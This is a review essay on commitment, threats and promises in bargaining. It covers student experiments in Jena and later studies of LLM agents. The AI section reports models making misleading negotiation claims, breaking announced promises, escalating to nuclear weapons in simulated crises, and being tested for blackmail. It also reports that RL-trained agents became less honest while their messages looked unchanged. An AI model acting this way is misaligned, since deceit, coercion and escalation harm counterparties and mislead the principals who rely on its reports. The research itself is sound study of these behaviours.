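Schelling's claim that a bargainer can gain by giving up a choice has led to many models but few experiments. Chlaß and Miettinen tested it on 288 students in Jena, Germany, in a study published in a peer-reviewed economics journal in January 2026. Each pair had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. The proposer offered the responder a share, and the responder set a minimum acceptable share. If the offer met the minimum, they divided the money as proposed. If it didn't, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the pair gained 10 euros by agreeing.

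The game had three versions, with 96 students in each:

- In the plain version, an Ultimatum Game, the proposer made the offer without knowing the responder's minimum.
- In the one-sided version, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. The software blocked any deal below it.
- In the two-sided version, both players committed at the same moment to the least they would take. Each then saw the other's commitment. If the two commitments added up to more than 12, no deal was possible.

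Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice. After each round, each student learned what their partner had done.

If everyone cares only about money, the proposer in the plain version offers nothing and keeps all 12 euros. In the one-sided version, the responder commits to 10. The proposer then gets 2 with or without a deal, and the theory assumes that an indifferent player will agree.

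In the two-sided version, any pair of commitments that adds up to exactly 12 can be an equilibrium, provided the proposer gets at least 2. But a proposer never gains by committing. If the proposer commits to 6 and the responder to 4, the proposer can keep 8, but could have done so without committing. If the responder has instead committed to 7, there is no deal and the proposer gets 2, whereas an uncommitted proposer could have offered 7 and kept 5. A careful proposer therefore stays uncommitted, and the responder again takes 10.

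### What people asked for

No responder committed to 10. In the one-sided version, about 80% of experienced responders committed to 5 or 6 euros, and most of the others asked for more. In the two-sided version, nearly everyone in both roles had settled on 5 or 6 by the end. Chlaß and Miettinen report an average responder commitment of 6.4 across the two versions, but their statistical method treats a commitment to 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 7, so the average in whole euros was probably close to 6.

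Their fitted trends give these approximate payoffs in euros:

| Version | Proposer, last round | Responder, last round | Total, first round | Total, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| One-sided | 5.7 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Two-sided | 6.1 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 12.2 |

The last total slightly exceeds the 12 euros available because the trends are straight lines. By the last round, responders who could commit earned over 2 euros more than those who couldn't, and proposers earned about the same in all three versions. The responders' extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. The plain version's total of 9.5 means about a quarter of its pairs still failed to agree after 15 rounds of practice. Almost every pair in the other two versions agreed.

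In the first round of the two-sided version, a total of 8.8 implies that about a third of pairs failed to agree, slightly more than in the plain version. The paper says that commitments made agreement more likely from the outset, but its trends for this version suggest otherwise. Students made some incompatible demands at first, as Schelling's letter writers did, but stopped once they had learned what strangers usually asked for. Two parties that meet only once, over something irreplaceable, don't have 15 practice rounds in which to learn this.

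The paper also contradicts itself by concluding that the responder earned more than the proposer in the one-sided version, when its results show no significant difference over the 16 rounds.

The late-round results are less certain than 96 students per version would normally make them, because the students learned from the behaviour of others in their group. Each version had three groups of 32, so its last rounds are closer to three independent cases than to 96. The first-round decisions were fully independent, and in them responders already committed to more than the minimums that responders set in the plain version. The responders' first commitments were also slightly higher in the one-sided version than in the two-sided one, but that difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.07).

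It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the commitments being binding. In the plain version, the proposer has to guess the least the responder will accept, and sometimes guesses wrong. A commitment removes this guesswork as well as binding the responder. The experiment didn't include a version in which responders announced a minimum but could still accept less, which would have separated these effects.

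### Were the responders too modest?

Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders didn't make full use of their power to commit. About 80% of experienced proposers in the plain version claimed 7 euros or more for themselves, while about 80% of experienced responders in the one-sided version claimed only 5 or 6. The incentives in these two positions are nearly the same with the roles reversed, so the claims should have matched.

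But they are mirror images only if both sides measure their gains from what they would get without a deal. Proposers offered 40% of the 12 euros on average, so they kept about 7.2. They would have had 2 without a deal, so they were claiming about 5.2 of the 10 euros that a deal creates. A responder who commits to 6 claims 6 of those 10, so by this measure the typical responder was slightly greedier than the average proposer. The extremes still differed. Seven proposers claimed 10 or more for themselves, 39 times in all, but no responder committed to as much as 10.

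Nash's solution, which shares the gains from a deal equally, would give the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5. Students who could commit mostly split the whole 12 equally, as if the 2 euros the proposer would get if talks failed didn't matter. This fits poorly with the theory of threats, in which a threat works by changing what each side gets if talks fail. If both sides think half of everything is fair, a small change in those payoffs may not affect the deal. The experiment kept the payoffs fixed, so it doesn't show how large a change people would respond to.

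### Commitments that help other people

Proposers in the two-sided version committed to about half, even though no individual proposer could gain by it. They gained as a group, because responders asked for about a third of a euro less than in the one-sided version, and by the last round proposers earned about 0.4 euros more. The two versions differed only in the proposers' power to commit, so that power probably caused both changes.

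This could happen because each proposer who commits makes higher demands riskier for responders, which protects the proposers those responders meet later. Suppose some proposers have committed to 6 and the others will accept any demand. A responder who asks for 6 always gets it. Asking for 7 works only with uncommitted proposers, so it earns less on average than asking for 6 if more than one proposer in seven has committed.

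It also did these proposers little harm. A commitment to 6 does harm only if the responder asks for more than 6, and by the later rounds almost no responder did. The equal split had become stable because everyone expected it.

The models of Ellingsen and Miettinen predict much more conflict, partly because commitments in those models are costly and sometimes fail at random. In the experiment, every commitment succeeded and cost nothing, so moderate commitments could survive.

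### Choosing how firmly to commit

Real negotiators usually decide how hard it will be for them to back down. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) gave responders that choice in a modified Ultimatum Game. Before seeing an offer, the responder announced a minimum and set their own penalty for accepting less.

Suppose a responder announces a minimum of 6 and a penalty of 4 for accepting less. An offer of 5 would leave the responder with 1 after the penalty, which is better than getting nothing by refusing. A proposer who works this out can offer 5. With a penalty of 6, no offer below the minimum is worth accepting, so the commitment is fully credible. A responder who refuses every offer below the minimum never pays the penalty, so raising it costs them nothing.

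Fewer than 40% of responders set the penalty high enough, even though proposers were more likely to make a larger offer when responders did so. Women were significantly more likely than men to choose a partly credible commitment. People who disliked unequal outcomes were also significantly more likely to choose one.

One explanation for the low penalties is that responders wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer was stubborn too. To test this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information made no difference to the responders' commitments, which suggests that they weren't choosing low penalties to leave room for a deal.

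In the Jena experiment, by contrast, responders asked for less when proposers could also commit. This might be because the Jena students had no way out of a clash, while Chen and colleagues' responders could leave themselves one by setting a low penalty. If most people prefer to keep a way out, experiments that impose irrevocable commitments will exaggerate how often people would bind themselves completely. Such experiments can still show what would happen between agents that do bind themselves.

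### Sending someone else

A bargainer can also delegate to someone with different incentives, as a motorist does with an insurance company. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested this in another Ultimatum Game. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to.

Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer's offer is already final and the proposer has nothing to gain from being bound to it. Refusing a delegate's offer may feel different from refusing the principal's, because the delegate isn't the one who profits most from the offer and may lose a fee if it is refused. A responder who wants to punish the principal may hesitate to hurt the delegate too.

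Responders who used a delegate got less when proposers couldn't observe the delegation, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Chlaß and Miettinen summarise the experiment as showing that a delegate helps either side if the other side can observe the delegate's incentives.

Suppose a responder pays a delegate only for bringing back at least 6 of the 12 euros. If the proposer has seen the contract, offering 5 is pointless, because the delegate gains nothing by accepting. If the proposer hasn't seen it, they may offer 2, assuming that the delegate is paid for any deal. The delegate then refuses, which neither the proposer nor the responder wanted.

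### Pretending to be stubborn

People can also try to look committed when they aren't. In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible negotiators imitate obstinate ones, and the dispute lasts until somebody gives in. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) reproduced the model in the laboratory by introducing bargainers who would never lower a certain demand. The other participants knew they might face one of them.

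As the model predicts, participants copied the obstinate demands. But they made aggressive demands more often than it predicts and held out longer before agreeing. Even the predicted delay is wasteful, and holding out longer wastes more.

Some participants instead opened with demands low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent. This saves time against someone who really is obstinate, but it rewards people who only pretend to be. Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful where people understand where the stubbornness comes from. Their experiment met that condition because the experimenters had created the stubbornness. Two governments, or two AI agents built by different companies, might not agree on which demands an obstinate opponent would make.

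Who imitates stubbornness also depends on what the bargainers know about each other. In a similar experiment by Malik, Mihm and colleagues (*Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*), men were more likely than women to copy the bargainers who never backed down, but only when neither side knew the other's gender. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs. The rules and the money were the same for everyone, so a model that includes only the rules and the money would miss these differences.

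### Refusing as punishment

Many of the failures in the plain version of the Jena game were punishments. A responder who turns down 3 euros loses 3, and the proposer, who would have kept 9, loses 7. The responder gains nothing from punishing the proposer, because they will never meet again. Such refusals are common in Ultimatum Games. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a survey of these experiments in which the average offer is 40–50% of the total and responders very often reject offers of 20% or less.

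The possibility of refusal probably helps responders as a group. If they accepted every offer, proposers who cared only about money would keep all 12 euros, but responders in the plain version averaged about 3.6 euros by the last round. Refusals also destroyed about a fifth of the money, leaving each pair with an average of only 9.5 euros in total. Some proposers might have made decent offers even without the risk of refusal, in which case refusals helped responders less for the same loss.

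An individual responder would earn more by accepting every offer and leaving other responders to refuse. Henrich and Boyd found this weakness in explanations of cooperation by punishment. The students moved slightly towards accepting every offer, and the average minimum they would accept fell by about 0.6 euros over the 16 rounds. Proposers claimed more over the same period, and deals failed about as often at the end as at the beginning.

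Chlaß and Miettinen fit these choices with a model of reciprocity in which players care about the other player's earnings as well as their own. They value the other's gains after a kind act, and the other's losses after an act that rules out an equal share for them. Valuing the other's losses in this way is a retributive preference, and its strength is the weight a player gives to those losses.

Much of the data fits a weight of two thirds on the other player's loss. If the responder refuses an offer of 3, the proposer loses 7. Two thirds of 7 is about 4.7, which is more than the 3 the responder gives up, so the responder refuses. If the responder refuses an offer of 4, the proposer loses 6, and two thirds of 6 is exactly 4, so the responder is just willing to accept. In the one-sided version, a proposer facing a demand for 7 gives up 3 to make the responder lose 7. A responder who expects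 this demands only 6.

The same weight doesn't fit the end of the one-sided version. About a fifth of the responders' commitments were still above 6 in the later rounds. If every proposer had a weight of two thirds, all of those deals would have failed, but the last-round total of 11.7 implies that only about 3% of all deals failed. Most proposers who faced an ambitious demand therefore gave in, and Chlaß and Miettinen say that proposers partly learned to do so. People seem to differ in how much they will lose to punish greed, and some punish less with experience.

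### Other explanations

Chlaß and Miettinen consider three other explanations. The first is a general dislike of unequal outcomes, which would draw everyone towards an even split. They argue that this can't explain why committed responders stayed so much closer to an even split than proposers in the plain version did, though this objection is weaker if players measure their gains from what they would get without a deal. The second is that people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them. This fits the responders' commitments in the one-sided version. But if responders' commitments vary at random, a proposer always does better on average by waiting to see them, so mistakes can't explain why nearly all proposers committed to half.

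The last explanation is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal money. In the plain version, the proposer has about a dozen options that lead to different payoffs, while the responder can only accept or refuse. A commitment by the responder reduces the proposer's options, and a commitment to 10 leaves only two, as many as the responder has. On this view, responders refuse low offers partly because they resent having so little say, and they become easier to satisfy once they can limit the proposer's choices.

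Chlaß and Miettinen tested this explanation with a questionnaire on how the students judge right and wrong. In the plain version, responders who gave more weight to equal rights set higher minimums, as the explanation predicts. But proposers who gave more weight to equal rights also asked for more for themselves, and this effect faded to zero only around round 15. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that these proposers may at first have seen the responder, who sets the minimum, as the one with the power. In the one-sided version, such proposers kept less for themselves, but the effect shrank as the responder's commitment rose and was almost exactly zero at 6, the most common commitment. These are correlations from a regression with many variables, so they are much weaker evidence than the comparison between the three versions.

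Limiting someone's choices can also provoke them. Chlaß and Miettinen compare their one-sided version with a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, in which agents put in less effort when a principal chose to restrict what they were allowed to do. The Jena responders mostly avoided a bad reaction by leaving the proposer a way to get half.

The students had little to lose. They went home with between 5 and 14 euros, and a responder could do no worse in any round than earn nothing. Nobody could take away what they already had, as a blackmailer might, and a proposer could not retaliate when an offer failed.

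The students also had a standard that everyone could see, because half of 12 euros is 6 and a euro is worth much the same to each of them. Agents with different values may have no such standard. Like the two farmers on the canal, they could make incompatible demands even if both were as moderate as the students in Jena.

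## Experiments with AI agents

The Jena experiment needed hundreds of students, but with AI agents an experimenter can run thousands of bargains, change one sentence of the instructions and run them all again. Most agents in recent experiments are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The experimenter describes a situation in a text called the *prompt*, and the model replies with a decision and often some reasoning. A model can give in on one run and refuse on the next, even with the same prompt, so researchers repeat each case and count how often the model gives in.

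### Giving in to threats

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) presents 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the person a model acts for, and the model has to decide whether to give in. In one of them, a fraudulent company called ScamCo presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. Each scenario has three versions. In the ordinary threat, ScamCo threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the pointless threat, it threatens to spend the money on something that matters to nobody.

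In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Others, including some of the strongest, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that these models learned to do so from their training text. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake very salty bread otherwise, they usually have a reason to think the bread will matter, so a model trained on stories expects the target to pay.

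A habit like this would lead to large losses, because an agent could threaten a harmless act that takes almost no effort and would gain even if hardly anyone gave in.

A model that refused every threat, or gave in to every threat, would have spoiled the experiment because it would already treat threats to burn money and threats to spread damaging rumours alike. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompt until the models' responses varied, and told the models not to give in to pointless threats. The rates in the main experiment depend on that prompt, so they don't measure how often the models would give in without it.

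The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones seem better at recognising threats. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent pressures another to approve something. When the target refused, it pointed out the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time it wrote that the coercion had no bearing on its assessment. Both figures cover only refusals, so they don't show how often the pressure worked.

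### Getting a model to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues compared several ways of making a model give in to surrogate threats exactly as often as to ordinary ones. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another was *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small set of examples. They collected a model's responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats.

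They also tried a three-step method that uses the model several times, each time with a fresh prompt:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat that ScamCo would otherwise have made.
3. It responds to the rewritten scenario, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The fresh prompts leave out the fact that nobody will get hurt. With that information, the model might refuse more often, much as a company might want a tougher agent once a surrogate goal protects it.

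To measure success, they ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Because a model that gives in half the time can easily do so in 8 or 12 of 20 runs, they corrected for this noise before averaging across scenarios. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, and the three-step method was nearly as close. The prompt alone did much worse on every model. It also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other methods barely did.

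Even a small difference in how often an agent gives in to ordinary and surrogate threats can change which kind a threatener makes. Suppose a threatener gains 40 when the agent pays and loses 10 when it has to carry out the threat, and the agent gives in to ordinary threats 40% of the time. The threatener then averages 10 per attempt. If the agent gives in to surrogate threats, here threats to burn money, only 37% of the time, they average 8.5, and the threatener goes back to threatening the principal. The designer could make the surrogate threat more attractive again with the kind of discount Baumann proposed, by having the agent treat a threat to burn about 7.5 like an ordinary threat that the threatener would lose 10 by carrying out.

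An agent that minds burnt money might also do foolish things when nobody is threatening it, such as campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues checked for this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons:

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
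| Prompt alone, model reasons first | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompt alone, model answers at once | Over 10 points |

The three-step method does well here because a scenario without a surrogate threat reaches the last step unchanged. The prompt alone also lowered the scores of one model, Claude 3 Opus, on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall. But with GPT-3.5, the only model they fine-tuned, it produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to write out the ordinary threat.

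The experiment tests whether the agent responds in the right way, but it has no threatener, so it doesn't test whether one would believe that the agent responds this way and switch to burning money. The scenarios also make the translation easy, because each surrogate threat has one obvious counterpart and the agent can only give in or refuse. A real company facing hostile advertisements could respond with its own, but it is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be.

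### Breaking promises

Threats and promises both depend on an agent keeping its word even after doing so has stopped being worthwhile. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* with nine models in six games for three to five players. Each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. The researchers wrote all the announcements, including the tested model's own, so that they could try every combination.

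The models broke their announced promises 56.6% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B least often, at 29.4%. Group size made little difference.

Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing, and a player who doesn't gets 1 as long as somebody else volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer, one of them can back out and gain 1 at no loss to the rest. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain this way without harming anyone. In another game, players put tokens into a pool that grows by half before they share it equally. With three players, someone who promised 5 tokens and gives none gains 2.5, while the other two lose 2.5 each. Models broke their promises 38% of the time when doing so would benefit them but harm the group.

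A player that ignored its own announcements would produce a figure similar to the headline one, so that figure does not necessarily show widespread deceit. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six. Such a player would break its promise half the time in the two-action games and five times in six in the others. If the games count equally, that averages 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. Most of the other models broke between 54% and 68% of their promises. They seem to have given their announcements little weight and picked whatever action looked best.

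The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. Shi and colleagues had another model grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of this reasoning showed little or no awareness that a promise was involved. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because written reasoning may leave out considerations that affected the choice.

The models also had little reason to keep these promises, because Shi and colleagues told them to maximise their payoffs and attributed to them promises they had never made. The researchers expect that models would also break promises they made themselves, but a model that chose its own promise might promise something it already wanted to do. At least under instructions like these, an AI agent's word does not bind it the way Schelling's "cross my heart" would. An opponent that knew these results would want to see a deposit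 or the agent's code before believing a threat.

### Attacking or waiting

Promises without penalties might still help if they change what agents expect of each other. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied this using a game in which two copies of the same model each decide every period whether to attack or wait. An agent does best by attacking while the other waits, second best if both wait, third best if both attack, and worst if it waits while the other attacks. The first attack ends the game, so nobody can punish the attacker, who loses only the peaceful periods that might have followed.

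Chupilkin ran 80 games of each of four versions, 20 with each of four models. In the plain version, the agents didn't know how long the game would last and couldn't communicate. The other versions each made one change:

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52 of 80 | 51 | 27 |
| Three agents instead of two | 65 of 80 | 59 | 51 |
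| Agents know there are ten periods | 80 of 80 | 60 | 52 |
| Agents can send public messages | 34 of 80 | 33 | 7 |

All the versions ended after ten periods, so the third version differed only in that the agents knew this. Attacking is better in the tenth period whatever the other agent does, because no periods follow. Two agents that foresee this have no future peace to preserve in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this reasoning before attacking. Anthropic's Sonnet model never attacked in the plain version, but all 20 of its games ended in war when the agents knew which period was last. Reasoning further ahead made these agents worse off, since both preferred ten peaceful periods to a war.

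The effect of messages is harder to explain. The share of games ending in war fell from 65% to 42.5% when agents could send them, even though agents could promise restraint and attack anyway. Chupilkin credits signalling and reciprocity, but nearly all the wars in both versions began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. Games that got through that period almost always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. The models may have held back because they expected to be able to communicate, or the longer prompt may have affected them in some other way.

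Some agents tried to write rules for themselves. A GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it one round ahead, so that nobody had to fear a surprise attack, but nothing enforced this. Almost half of GPT-5's public messages openly argued for attacking. Across the four versions, 77 of its 80 games ended in war, compared with 26 of 80 for Sonnet.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

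*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that binding agreements worked better than messages. It had six models play four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

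Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the *contract* version, the players can agree on payments that depend on what each player does. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

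In the *mediation* version, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone can read. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player who does so alone. This works like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself. In both versions, the models wrote the proposals and voted on which one to use.

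The remaining versions relied on memory. Players either met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, or changed partners and saw some of each new partner's history. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

| Version | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
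| Changing partners, with each partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to the best performers. No model changes its behaviour, so cooperation rises only because the models that cooperate badly disappear. The result therefore depends on users being free to stop using those models.

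In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all support full cooperation. In practice they performed differently because some were harder for the models to use. One good contract was usually enough for cooperation, since most models recognised and accepted it. Mediation did slightly worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to let the mediator decide for them, even when it was in their interest.

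A group that punishes cheats needs to distinguish an agent that cheated from one that refused to cooperate with a cheat. Information about an agent's earlier partners makes this possible, but it lowered cooperation in these experiments. Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. Defecting in these games usually earns a player more points anyway, so defecting against defectors doesn't show that a model would give something up to punish them.

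Contracts took effect only after a vote and the players' acceptance. No model could bind itself alone, the way a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel, so the benchmark tests commitment only in its least dangerous form. The models had more trouble with contracts in the Trust Game, where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns. Most models' proposals in that game would have made cooperation stable only 50–67% of the time, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

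### Bargaining over a price

Agents who bargain prefer different deals, a conflict that the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out. Earlier language models responded to it by giving way. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and then GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program traded the same chips. The program asked for more than it gave, had many offers rejected and still earned the most. The language models rarely had offers rejected, but they sometimes offered as many as five chips for one. People mostly proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips, and GPT-4o earned about as much as they did.

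More recent models still nearly always reach a deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran 320 negotiations with each of five models over groceries such as rice and soap. Buyer and seller each had a private price limit and six rounds to send messages and name prices. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always possible, and at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition ended in one.

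In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's limit. Theory predicts that the informed side will do better, but it did worse with all five models. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated and only the seller was informed, the buyer took 70% of the gains from trade and the seller 29%. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side, which could see there was room for a deal, moved towards it. The uninformed side's advantage is similar to that of Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages.

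A judging model scored the informed agents between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, which corresponds to misleading claims that are technically true. The agents gained nothing from these claims, but they didn't lose by being too honest either.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was its share of the gains from trade, or zero if it made no deal. Suppose a bag of rice is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer. Training only the buyer, in negotiations where it knew the seller's limit, lowered the average price by the equivalent of 45 cents. Training only the seller raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training algorithm. In the 47-cent case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money.

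The trained agents also became less honest, by about 0.35 points for the buyer and up to 0.72 for the seller, although nobody had rewarded them for lying. In a sample exchange from one of the models that learned both roles, however, the messages were as bland as before and only the prices had become more aggressive. A principal who read the conversation without looking at the prices might not notice the change.

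When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains compared with untrained agents. In one condition, the seller gained the equivalent of 15 cents on the bag of rice and the buyer lost 22 cents.

The agent was rewarded only for its own profit, so it had no reason to want the other side to lose. The loss came from demands that left no room for a deal, as in the commitment models, although these agents could not commit to anything. Tewolde and colleagues cite research going back to Sandholm and Crites in 1996 that found a related pattern, in which agents that learned independently in one-off dilemmas tended to settle on defection.

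The training results come from one small model, which wasn't allowed to reason before answering, and one set of bargaining rules. A larger model might learn to stop just short of the demand that ends the talks. It would then waste less but could take even more from an untrained partner.

### Coercion by AI agents

Few of these experiments let an agent harm another one for refusing. The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) do. Three models played rival powers in 21 games, and each turn they sent signals about their intentions and chose how far to escalate. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent seldom backed down on the next turn:

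| Model that used nuclear weapons | Turns | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 2 |

The overall rate is 4 in 28, or 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%, and the differences between the models could easily be chance. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after turns without nuclear weapons, because 14% might count as a success if they almost never did.

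The games are more informative about credibility. GPT-5.2 often signalled stronger action than it took. A Claude opponent wrote that GPT-5.2 consistently backed down and lacked resolve, and it discounted GPT-5.2's later threats. This is how reputation should work according to the theory. But when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline, it used nuclear weapons despite its earlier restraint. An opponent that had learned from its past behaviour would have been least prepared for it then. This is DiGiovanni's reason for doubting that agents can predict each other from earlier, less dangerous encounters.

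Other tests examine whether an AI assistant will blackmail the people it works with. The assistant has private information about someone, and a judging model decides whether it used that information as leverage. The result depends heavily on how blackmail is defined, as the judge's instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) show. The judge has to look for a condition of the form "if you don't do this, I will do that" and an attempt to win a concession. Veiled threats count, but only considering blackmail does not, and neither does telling an employee's boss about an affair to get the employee fired.

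That matches the distinction between a threat and plain harm, but it limits what a developer can learn from a low blackmail rate. An assistant that exposes the employee without warning scores as well as one that does nothing, although the employee might have preferred the chance to give in. Such a test also measures only whether the assistant makes the threat, not what it does after the employee refuses, which determines whether anyone gets hurt.

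### Instructions, stakes and the age of the models

In several of these experiments, the instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and took about three rounds, whereas a perfectly rational pair would have needed 1.25 on average. The division of gains between buyer and seller depended mostly on a number in the prompt that specified how patient each agent should be. This number explained 90% of the variation that the experiment produced.

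A principal can set that number to anything, whatever a delay would really cost. This is an easy way to delegate to a tougher negotiator, like the motorist's insurance company, and every principal can use it. An experimenter who finds one model "tougher" than another may also have found a difference in how the two respond to the same wording. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers and no messages, the share won by buyers running on GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, while results for the larger Google models shifted in favour of sellers.

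Models from different companies still bargained differently when given identical prompts. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The least capable models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, and the most capable never did. An agent that can't tell when a deal is worse than no deal can't judge a threat either, because judging a threat requires comparing the results of giving in and refusing.

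Most of the models also recognised that they were playing a game. Chupilkin stated this in the prompt, as did Shi and colleagues, and a model may treat bluffing and surprise attacks as part of the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it appears so often in their training text. A model that recognises the game can repeat a textbook answer, as several did when they reasoned backwards from the tenth period. The same model might act differently if the same payoffs were presented as a dispute over a late delivery, without the game's familiar name.

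The models' points and burnt dollars existed only in the prompt, whereas the students in Jena played for real money. This may matter less for a model than for a person, since a deployed agent also learns what is at stake from text. But a deployed agent's principal will have trained or instructed it to care about particular results. These experiments usually told the model to maximise its own payoff, which is only one of many instructions a principal might give.

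The results also go out of date quickly. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and published two years later. Of the six models Tewolde and colleagues tested, only the one from 2024 cooperated without a contract or some other device. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Fontana and colleagues that earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. That finding would be a poor guide to models that defect against nearly every partner that has just defected.

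## Evidence from real threats: kidnapping, state crises, pricing software and deployed agents

Experimenters see every offer and refusal, but outside the laboratory people mostly hear about threats that failed. When a threat works, the threatener doesn't carry it out, and both sides may keep quiet about it. An agent that expects a refusal usually makes no threat. Known threats are therefore a poor guide to how often threats would work or how often threateners would carry them out.

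Threats meant to prevent something are the hardest to study. The political scientists Lebow and Stein (1990) examined two prominent studies of deterrence and argued that neither adequately addressed how difficult it is to identify a success. If a state warns a rival not to invade and the rival doesn't, the warning may have worked, or the rival may never have planned to invade.

The same doubt applies to Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. No such attack came, but that isn't evidence of deterrence if nobody ever intended to attack. The system also couldn't have deterred anyone who didn't know about it. It is well established that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, but accounts differ on whether it could launch without a human decision, and the claim that it helped keep the peace is a guess.

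### Paying kidnappers

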